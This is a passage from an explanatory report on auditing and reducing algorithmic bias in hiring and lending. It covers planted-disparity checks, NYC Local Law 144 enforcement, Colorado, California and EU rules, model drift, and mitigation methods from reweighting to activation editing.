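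These criticisms are fair, but the measures still have uses. A selection rate cannot show that a project is a bad idea, and nobody should expect it to. The toolkit misleads only if someone treats a passing score as an answer to questions the toolkit does not address.

### Who checks the checker?

Even though every tool for finding bias may be biased, an auditor doesn't need an endless series of tools, each used to check the one before. That would be necessary only if checking a tool required a perfect one, and people often check imperfect instruments without perfect ones. For example, someone who suspects that a bathroom scale reads two kilos too high can put a ten-kilo weight on it.

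The equivalent of the weight is a planted disparity, a known difference that the auditor inserts into the data to see whether the audit finds it. Suppose an auditor knows everyone's real group and has records in which an employer selected 500 of 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B. The auditor changes 100 of B's acceptances to rejections, which creates a gap of ten percentage points, then runs the audit using guessed groups. If the guesses are wrong for a random 20% of each group, the audit will show a gap of only six points. The auditor learns, without needing a perfect tool for comparison, that the tool misses two fifths of a gap like this one.

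Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in their triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Disparity found | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method reliably found the two larger disparities, but the intervals for the two smaller ones include zero, so an auditor could not have distinguished them from chance. Most of the effects that studies disagree about are of this smaller size. Planting a disparity also tests only whether the method can detect the kind of bias the auditor planted, so a name test that passes this check may still miss bias against a dialect.

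Auditors can look for false alarms with the opposite method, a comparison that should show no difference. The control set that exposed the misleading multiple-choice question was a test of this kind. Dasanaike used another to check a rule for spotting middle names that are really surnames. The rule was meant to find maiden names, which many women in the southern states keep as middle names. It should seldom apply to men, who rarely change their names. In North Carolina it picked out 42% of women who shared a partner's surname but 12% of men, which suggests that most, though not all, of the names it found for women were maiden names.

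Several methods together are more trustworthy than one if they have different weaknesses. Surnames and photographs both give imperfect information about race, but for different reasons, so the disagreement between them in Greenwald and colleagues' study was a useful warning. Adding methods with the same weakness helps little. The 23 judges in *StereoTales* underrated stereotypes about class even on average, so using more models of the same kind would probably not have corrected the error. Two audits that use the same faulty labels will also reach the same wrong result.

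If an auditor publishes the error rates of its guesses about people's groups, readers can correct the result or at least judge how far to trust it. Suppose an auditor reports a gap of 18 points and states that the guesses were wrong for a random 20% of each of two equal groups. Readers can then divide 18 by 0.6 to get the true gap of 30. Real errors rarely follow such a simple pattern, and to measure them the auditor needs reliable group data for at least a sample of people, so self-reported race for a few thousand applicants may be more valuable than guesses for a million.

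These checks stop the regress for questions of fact, but they do not settle which measure is right, and an auditor's incentives may affect that choice. Even if ProPublica and Northpointe had each planted a disparity in the COMPAS data and shown that their own method found it, they would still have disagreed about whether error rates or precision mattered. Similarly, Greenwald and colleagues do not regard any measure of race as the truth. Someone may identify as Black but not look Black to a loan officer. A photograph may be the better record for testing whether the officer discriminated on sight, but the person's own answer is the better record for testing whether people who identify as Black can get loans.

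## Who audits, with what access and under which laws

An auditor needs a company's records before planting a disparity in them, and can publish the result only if nobody has the right to block it. Access to the records and freedom to publish both depend largely on who the auditor works for.

### Employees, paid firms and independent researchers

| Auditor | What the auditor can usually see | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
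|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Code, training data, scores and outcomes | The company | The company |
| An outside firm that the company hires | Whatever the company agrees to share | The company | Usually the company, under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Independent researchers and journalists | Public records, the finished product, or data from a willing company | Universities, charities or news organisations | The researchers, unless they accepted conditions |

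The parties can negotiate other terms. Pymetrics, for example, shared its data with outside researchers without keeping a veto over their findings.

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them. They note that internal auditors get better access and more cooperation than outsiders, but that internal audits can give false assurance, which critics call "audit washing". Readers can infer little about method from the word "audit" alone. In a survey of 152 practitioners they cite, only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

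*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, an article in The Markup, describes the pressures on paid outside auditors. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, said companies most often turn the firm down on their lawyers' advice. If an audit finds a problem the company can't fix, the company can no longer claim it didn't know. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, had refused work from companies that insisted on reviewing an audit before its release. Nondisclosure agreements also prevent auditors from comparing one another's work.

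Independent researchers avoid these pressures but have less access to the systems they audit. ProPublica could compare COMPAS scores with later arrests, but it could not inspect how Northpointe calculated the scores. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who has audited Amazon's facial recognition, says outsiders who test software without permission may also break computer-access laws.

### HireVue's account of its own audit

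HireVue sells hiring software to large employers, including Walmart and Goldman Sachs. After critics said that its scoring of video interviews was biased, it hired ORCAA to carry out an audit. In January 2021, HireVue said in a press release that the audit had found its predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered one hiring test for people early in their careers. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, customers, job candidates and experts on fairness to identify their concerns. It did not examine HireVue's code or training data. Several magazines accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit, and Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, said using the audit as marketing damaged the whole field.

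HireVue replied that it had made the report public, that the press release stated the audit's scope, and that ORCAA had asked to study a single use. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the company had not limited ORCAA's access. O'Neil said she could not comment, so The Markup had only the client's account of how the two sides agreed on the scope.

Even if HireVue's account is right, the quoted sentence describes the audit poorly. Interviews can reveal harms nobody has thought to measure, but they cannot establish that a model selects groups at similar rates. Someone who read only that sentence would not know which product ORCAA examined or that the audit did not cover the training data.

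### How New York City's audit law works

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) takes the decision to audit out of the company's hands. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city has had to follow these steps:

1. Hire an independent auditor. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor.
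2. Have the auditor calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.
3. Publish a summary on the employer's website, including the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.
4. Tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and let them request an alternative process.
5. Repeat the audit within a year or stop using the tool.

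The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The independence rules do not remove the main financial tie, because the employer still has to find and hire the auditor, as *Auditing Work* (2024) describes.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.4 complies by publishing it, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination lawsuit. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

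If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this method can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 520 of the 1,000 people in group A and 480 of the 1,000 in group B score above the median. B's impact ratio, which is its share divided by A's, is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them come from A, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

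Missing data can also change the result. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. The calculation leaves out another 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the rate for White applicants stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8. The only published ratio below 0.8 in the example is for Native American women; the tool selected 7 of 17. An auditor could omit that ratio, because the rules make it optional for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

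### How employers decide that the law does not apply

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives a model's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, provided the score never overrules the recruiter.

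Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are exempt, as Consumer Reports points out in *New Research*, and they do not have to publish their reasons. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), which is named after this problem, checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for candidates.

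Other counts are also low. Gaebler and colleagues cite 19 audits published in the law's first six months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. The gap between these two figures overstates the number of missing audits, because such software doesn't always include automated screening and not every company hires in New York.

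Gerchick and colleagues found no public register of audits kept by the city. Some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, so readers could not see whether the results had changed. Many reports lacked demographic data, combined results in ways that readers could not follow, or used test data instead of records of real applicants. The researchers found that, depending on what the missing data contained, the tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

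### Official reviews of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement system ineffective. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Nobody had fully investigated these potential cases. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit.

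The department relied mainly on complaints, but few of them could reach it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and review published audits more closely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, citing limited resources. It also said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because it had not been looking for any. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, expect stricter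 enforcement, but employers that publish nothing will be as hard to catch as before because of these refusals.

### When an audit expires

New York accepts an audit for a year, which assumes that the tool stays roughly the same. An employer can ensure this if it builds and runs its own model, but not if it sends applications to a language model on a provider's servers, because the provider decides when to change or replace the model.

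Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long such an audit stays accurate. In September 2025, Facchini had models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The business pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied across 216 combinations, and each model received each combination 25 times. Facchini repeated the test with the models available in September and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in all.

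By the second test, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and DeepSeek's was no longer available through the service used in the first test. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still ran under its old name. Given the same prompts, it offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more than others in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. An advantage for French names over White American ones had disappeared by 2026.

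Together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). But no single effect had changed significantly under the strictest test, which accounted for the small number of names and for testing nine effects at once. An auditor could conclude that the 2025 results no longer described the model, but could not tell which of them had become wrong. The cause of the changes is also unknown, partly because the 2025 records do not identify the model the provider used to answer.

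When one model replaces another, a bias can move from one part of the decision to another. Among founders whom DeepSeek's older model funded, those from elite universities received €30,435 more than the rest. With the newer model, this gap fell to €9,403, but the gap between the shares of elite-university and other founders who were funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An audit of the amounts alone would have shown an improvement.

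The general preference for elite universities persisted through every change of model and appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, though its size varied. Facchini does not call it unfair, since education is not a protected trait and investors may have reason to value it. The study used this preference because it was large enough to track over time, while smaller biases linked to names would be harder to follow.

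Providers give little warning of changes. Their stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months, and they can edit the web pages where they publish these periods. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider had stated six months but gave three. In one of them, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027. In the same month, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, which an employer that only used the model would not see.

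An employer can still keep an audit useful if it keeps the right evidence:

- the model version it requested and the version the provider reported, for every decision
- the exact prompts, settings and scoring rules used in the audit
- separate results for each part of the decision, such as whether to hire and how much to pay
- the results of a fixed set of test cases, which it runs regularly and whenever the provider announces a change

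The last item is necessary because version records do not capture every change in a model's behavior. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although the reported version stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once, so could not tell whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids most of the problem, because nobody else can change the model.

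### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before enforcing it. The old law would have required companies to take steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The replacement drops that requirement, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026).

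Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. It does not require a bias audit. A company must tell people that it uses a decision system and, if the result is unfavourable, explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", have the decision reviewed by someone with the training and authority to change it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

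Unlike New York's law, this one also requires a developer to notify its customers, within a reasonable time, of updates likely to affect a system's output, including changes to model parameters and default settings. This would help an employer decide when to repeat an audit. But the duty applies only to systems sold or configured for such decisions, so the provider of a general-purpose model inside a hiring product may not have to notify anyone.

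When a vendor's system discriminates, courts applying Colorado's existing discrimination laws must now divide fault between the developer and the company using the system. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own part to the other.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human, but they cover fewer systems, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. The table applies the three definitions to an invented employer that is large enough for California's rules to apply. In the last two rows, a trained reviewer considers all the evidence and makes the decision.

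| How the employer uses the model's score | New York City | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below a threshold, with no human review | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

California also exempts some hiring tools from the opt-out and appeal requirements if they assess only a person's ability to do the job, work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants this exemption has a reason to test its tool even though nobody has ordered an audit.

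The AI company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law in April 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports in *Colorado's AI Landscape* that the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce it. Mills (2026) writes in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended, which probably refers to the 2024 law, since the new law had not yet taken effect.

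In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's challenge might also delay the new law. But the attorney general's October draft rules kept the January start date, and Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date in late November.

Early enforcement may be light, since the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for a delay of at least a year after the final rules. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

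### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for recruiting or evaluating workers as high-risk. The software's maker must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and monitor it once it is in use. For hiring software, the maker can carry out the assessment itself, whereas New York requires an outside audit. Facchini adds that the Act seems to set no notice period for changes to a general-purpose model inside such a product.

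The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest. The 2026 date may therefore have changed, and can be checked against the current consolidated text.

Many American auditors lack data on people's race and so guess it. European privacy law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive traits. Article 10(5) of the Act lets makers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit who can see the data, must not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission does not help a maker that never collected the data or whose applicants decline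 to give it.

### The federal retreat in the United States

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Congress wrote that liability into Title VII in 1991, and neither the order nor the Justice Department's later opinion against the Uniform Guidelines repeals it, so rejected applicants can still sue. Withdrawing the guidelines would not end New York City's audits either, because the city's own rules contain the formula for the impact ratio.

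The administration has also opposed state laws. A federal proposal in July 2026 singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

With less federal enforcement, private lawsuits matter more. The best-known is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in a California federal court in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies this. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers, which would make a software vendor directly liable. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided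 whether the software had discriminated.

In a lawsuit, a court can also order a vendor to give outsiders internal records that no auditor could obtain by negotiation. But this happens after the applicants have lost the jobs, and a settlement may keep the records secret.

### The case for and against mandatory audits

The strongest argument for requiring audits is that companies have good reasons not to commission them. O'Neil's would-be clients preferred not to know about problems they could not fix, and a legal duty does not let them avoid finding out. Mandatory publication also lets outsiders check the auditors' work. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise New York's audits in detail only because the law had forced employers to post them.

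Critics reply that a narrow audit may be worse than none if people mistake it for proof of fairness. New York's law requires only a few ratios, but when it took effect, some news reports said employers would have to prove their software was not sexist or racist. The law does not cover age or disability, and an auditor can pool many jobs and so hide gaps in individual positions. An employer or auditor can also choose the data that give the best result.

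A mandate may also discourage employers from using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers in New York had avoided them even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. The experiments with invented applications showed that human recruiters also discriminate, and New York does not require audits of human recruiters.

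New York's results are better evidence against the design of its law than against mandatory audits in general. Legislators could define which tools are covered instead of leaving employers to decide, keep a public register, require results for each position, and require a new audit when the model changes. Even a well-designed mandate might not reduce discrimination. The studies of New York's law counted reports and checked their quality, but did not measure whether applicants were treated more fairly.

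Publishing a problem also does not oblige anyone to fix it. Raji told The Markup that even a good audit may not lead a company to act. The federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Democratic lawmakers introduced in 2019, would have required companies to fix the biases their audits found, but it never came to a vote.

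## Reducing bias once it has been found

An institution that decides to fix a bias has to find its cause, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. Adding more applicants from group B to the training data would help if it contained too few of them, but not if managers had underrated the ones already there. The table lists common causes, the evidence that would point to each, and the remedy to try first.

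| Cause | Evidence for it | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people from the group | Errors fall as the sample grows | Add more people |
| Little information about each person | Errors stay high however many people are added | Add better records |
| Faulty label | People with equal scores differ on a better measure of the outcome | Change the label |
| Misleading input | The input predicts the label but not the true outcome | Drop or replace the input |
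| Badly placed threshold | The score is calibrated, but many qualified people fall just below the line | Move the threshold |
| Different base rates | Precision and true positive rates are equal, and the labels hold up | Change what the score is used for, or the conditions behind the difference |

Assumang, Eleweke and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies in *Bias Mitigation in Big Data Systems* and concluded that success depends more on matching the method to the source of the bias than on finding the best algorithm. They sort the technical methods by whether developers change the training data, the training itself or the decisions based on the model's scores. Changing the decisions is the most practical method for an employer that bought its software and cannot retrain it.

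### Why deleting the protected attribute usually fails

The simplest approach is to remove race or sex from the inputs. This stops a model from using the attribute directly, but the model can still use proxies for it, and removing the attribute does not correct a faulty label. The American health software left out race and still underestimated how ill Black patients were.

Deleting the protected attribute can make predictions less fair. Suppose applicants from group B have had less coaching, so they score ten points lower on an entrance test than equally capable applicants from group A. A model given each person's group can learn that a 70 from B means the same as an 80 from A. Without that information, it treats every 70 alike, so it underestimates B's applicants and overestimates A's. The institution also needs the attribute to check for bias, so it should keep a record of it for testing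 even if the model isn't allowed to use it.

### Reweighting the training data

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a method that leaves every record as it is but changes how much each one counts in training. For a person in group g with label y,

weight = P(g) × P(y) / P(g and y)

The numerator is how common this combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the running example, each group makes up half the applicants, and 35% of all applicants are qualified.

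| Training examples | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, qualified | 500 | 0.70 | 350 |
| A, not qualified | 500 | 1.30 | 650 |
| B, qualified | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| B, not qualified | 800 | 0.81 | 650 |

A mistake about a qualified person from B now counts two and a half times as much in training as a mistake about a qualified person from A. This weighting makes both groups appear to have a base rate of 35%, so the model is less likely to favor features that are merely common in A.

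If the original labels were right, the new base rates are wrong, and the model will tend to overestimate people in B and underestimate people in A. If managers underrated 100 capable people in B, the weighted base rate may be closer to the truth, but the method still counts those 100 as failures. It gives extra weight to the people in B whom the managers recognised, and they may have different strengths from the people the managers overlooked.

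### Penalising a gap during training

Developers can instead change what the model tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average error. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

total = average error + λ × gap between the groups

Training can minimise the error rate plus λ times the gap between groups, which might be a gap in selection rates or true positive rates. The developer chooses λ. Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 30 points, while another has an error rate of 13% and a gap of 10 points. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.13 and 0.14, so training favours the more accurate model. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.16 and 0.15, so it favours the model with the smaller gap. The developer cannot estimate the right λ from the data, because it depends on how much accuracy the institution is willing to give up.

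The developer needs data on people's groups to train the model, but the finished model can run without it. This is often a legal advantage, but it can have odd results. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova pointed out in 2018 that a model trained to select more women, without sex as an input, may favor traits that women in the data tend to have, such as long hair. It then helps long-haired men and harms short-haired women.

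### Separate thresholds for each group

In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro described how to adjust decisions without touching the model. Their simpler standard, equal opportunity, needs one threshold per group, t_A and t_B, such that

P(score ≥ t_A | qualified, group A) = P(score ≥ t_B | qualified, group B)

The employer calculates the true positive rate at every possible threshold in each group, then picks one threshold for each group so that the rates match. Equalised odds, a stricter standard, also requires equal false positive rates, and meeting it may require making some decisions at random.

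In the running example, both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, but the false positive rate is 20% in A and 5% in B. If the employer has only the system's yes-or-no answers, it can equalise both rates by rejecting a random 4% of the people from B whom the system selected and accepting a random 16% of those it rejected. B's true positive rate stays at 80%, and its false positive rate rises to 20%. However, this makes decisions about B less accurate, and a few qualified people are rejected at random. With the system's full scores, the employer might be able to equalise the rates while losing less accuracy.

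Adjusting thresholds can also equalise selection rates, or bring them within the four-fifths rule. The employer could meet the rule by lowering B's threshold to select 400 people from B instead of 200, since 40% is four-fifths of A's 50%. According to the labels, only 200 people in B are qualified, so B's precision would fall from 80% to at most 50%.

The real loss depends on whether the labels are right. The table gives the number of capable people among those selected from B, assuming, as before, that the system originally selected 5% of the people managers had underrated.

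| Underrated people in B | Original 200 selections | 400 selections, if the extra 200 are chosen perfectly | 400 selections, if the extra 200 are chosen at random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 160 (80%) | 200 (50%) | 170 (42.5%) |
| 100 | 165 (82.5%) | 300 (75%) | 199 (50%) |
| 200 | 170 (85%) | 370 (92.5%) | 228 (57%) |

If managers underrated 200 people, the employer could in principle hire twice as many people from B and still get a higher share of capable ones than before. However, a model trained on the managers' ratings will give those 200 people low scores, so lowering the threshold may find few of them. Correcting the labels and retraining would help more. An employer that keeps using the same managers' ratings may also never notice the benefit, because the ratings will understate the new recruits' ability.

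American employers can rarely set different cut-off scores for different groups, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to do so on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Methods that use group data only to build or choose a model, and then apply the same rule to every applicant, carry less legal risk. The *Ricci* decision is also a reason to compare models before using one on real applicants, since New Haven lost that case after discarding test results once it had seen who passed.

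### Levelling down

The employer could also satisfy the four-fifths rule by cutting A's selections from 500 to 250, without selecting anyone else from B. At least 150 qualified people from A would lose their places and nobody would gain, which philosophers call levelling down.

An optimiser that only has to close a gap in selection rates may well do so by rejecting qualified people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how to move from perfectly accurate decisions to equal selection rates with the least loss, either by rejecting qualified people from the group with more of them or by selecting unqualified people from the other group. Which method loses less depends on the size of the groups and the relative loss from each kind of mistake, not on whether anyone benefits.

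Developers can rule out levelling down by requiring that no group's results get worse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines a better algorithm as one that is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and improves in one of these respects. Requiring this is a sensible default for medical diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient takes nothing from another. The requirement is harder to apply when places are limited. If the employer has exactly 700 jobs, it can meet the four-fifths rule by taking 388 people from A and 312 from B. A loses 112 places, but B gains them, so the objection to levelling down does not apply.

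### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An employer can lose a disparate-impact case by refusing an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative. This rule has led to the idea of a less discriminatory algorithm, a model that predicts as well as the existing one but has a smaller gap in selection rates. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such a model "almost always exists" and that companies should have a duty to make a reasonable search for one.

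Equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. The system in the running example makes 280 mistakes about 2,000 applicants, so it is 86% accurate. Another system might wrongly reject 140 qualified people from A, wrongly select 140 unqualified people from B and make no other mistakes. It would be just as accurate, but it would select 360 people from A and 340 from B, so its impact ratio would be 0.94 instead of 0.4. It would also reject 40 more qualified people from A than the first system does, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone.

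Laufer and colleagues proved how accurate a system must be before equal selection rates have a cost. They measure its usefulness as U = true positive rate − λ × false positive rate, where λ is the relative importance of mistaken selections. Let group A have the higher base rate. A rule with equal selection rates and at least the same usefulness exists whenever U is no higher than

U* = 1 − (difference in base rates) × the smaller of n_A/n₊ and λ × n_B/n₋

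Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people. In the running example with λ = 1, the limit is 1 − 0.3 × 1,000/1,300, or 0.77. The employer's system has an overall true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10.8%, so its usefulness is 0.69. This is below the limit, so a company with such a system cannot argue that the gap was mathematically unavoidable.

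But the proof allows rules that no employer could use, including ones that require knowing in advance who is qualified. Laufer and colleagues accept that a usable alternative may be unavailable or hard to find. They also proved that finding the best one is NP-hard, so the problem is believed to have no fast general solution. This is a weak excuse for not searching, because they found a fast method for getting as close to the best as one likes. However, the method requires complete information about the population, and real companies have only samples.

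A practical search is much simpler. The developer retrains the same kind of model many times with small random changes, discards the inaccurate versions, and keeps the one with the smallest gap on data set aside for the purpose. Laufer and colleagues chose from up to 100 versions this way and tested their choices on fresh data. On a standard income dataset, the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about one point for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful. On a smaller credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant reduction. The version they picked often did not have the smallest gap on fresh data, so a court should not assume bad faith when a company has rejected a model that later looks better.

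*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when a developer can stop searching for a less biased model. Suppose a developer has trained 60 models, and the smallest gap so far is 10 points. If more than 5% of the models that the training procedure could produce had a smaller gap, the chance of 60 models all missing them would be less than 5%, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the next model has at most a 5% chance of having a smaller gap. It could reduce the gap by no more than 10 points, so the expected gain from training it is at most half a point. If that is not worth the cost of training, the developer can stop and keep the calculation as evidence. The published rule uses a stricter bound, so that developers can check after every model without weakening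 the guarantee.

Hays and colleagues tried the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap between groups often varied by about 20% across retrained models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each further one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Computing time for roughly four million small models would have cost about $165. However, each dataset had only 3,000 people, and the researchers expect less variation and higher costs with the much larger datasets that lenders use. The rule also covers only repetitions of one training procedure, so a company cannot use it to judge whether a different label or better records would help more.

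People suing a company have a different problem, because it is too easy to find a model that looks better on old data. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a rule that selects everyone in the company's original data who proved qualified, and everyone in its later data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and shows no gap between groups on the second, but it would be useless for the next applicant. They conclude that a court has to judge how an alternative would probably perform on new people, partly by checking whether it is much more complicated than the company's model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) presents a method for proving that an alternative exists when the person suing has little data and computing power.

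Companies do not always search seriously for ways to reduce bias. Some people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* described lenders that would accept no loss of performance in return for smaller disparities. Others said that unclear rules had led them to focus on writing justifications that a regulator would accept instead of reducing disparities. The law encourages this because a company with a good enough business reason does not have to remove every disparity.

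### Instructing or editing a language model

An employer that uses a language model usually cannot retrain it, but can instruct it not to discriminate. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, such instructions worked with simple prompts, but all four versions they tried failed with more realistic ones. In Mistral Small, one of the four open-weight models they tested, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates after they added a description of Meta to the prompt.

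Under the same conditions, three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but deleting it made little difference.

In tests of older models, Gerszberg and colleagues also found that prompts were unreliable. Neither a statement about diversity and fairness nor a request for reasons consistently reduced gender bias. Asking for reasons did make the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

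The alternative is to edit the model's internal representation of race or sex. As a language model processes a text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing:

1. Give the model texts that differ in the race they signal, and calculate the average activations for each race, r₊ and r₋.
2. Take the difference between the averages, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u, that represents race.
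3. Measure how far each average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. Whenever the model reads an application, replace its activations v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u. Here v·u is how far v lies along the direction.

If the two averages are at 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. The edit moves applications at 2.8 and 1.3 to 2 and leaves the rest of their activations unchanged. The researchers did this in every layer of the model, for race and sex together.

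In the realistic tests, the edit usually cut the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. The direction came from a separate set of invented texts, yet the edit also reduced the gap linked to colleges. This is good evidence that it does more than hide particular names. On a general knowledge test, two models lost less than half a point, but the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. That test does not measure whether a model can still recognise the better candidate, which an employer should check separately.

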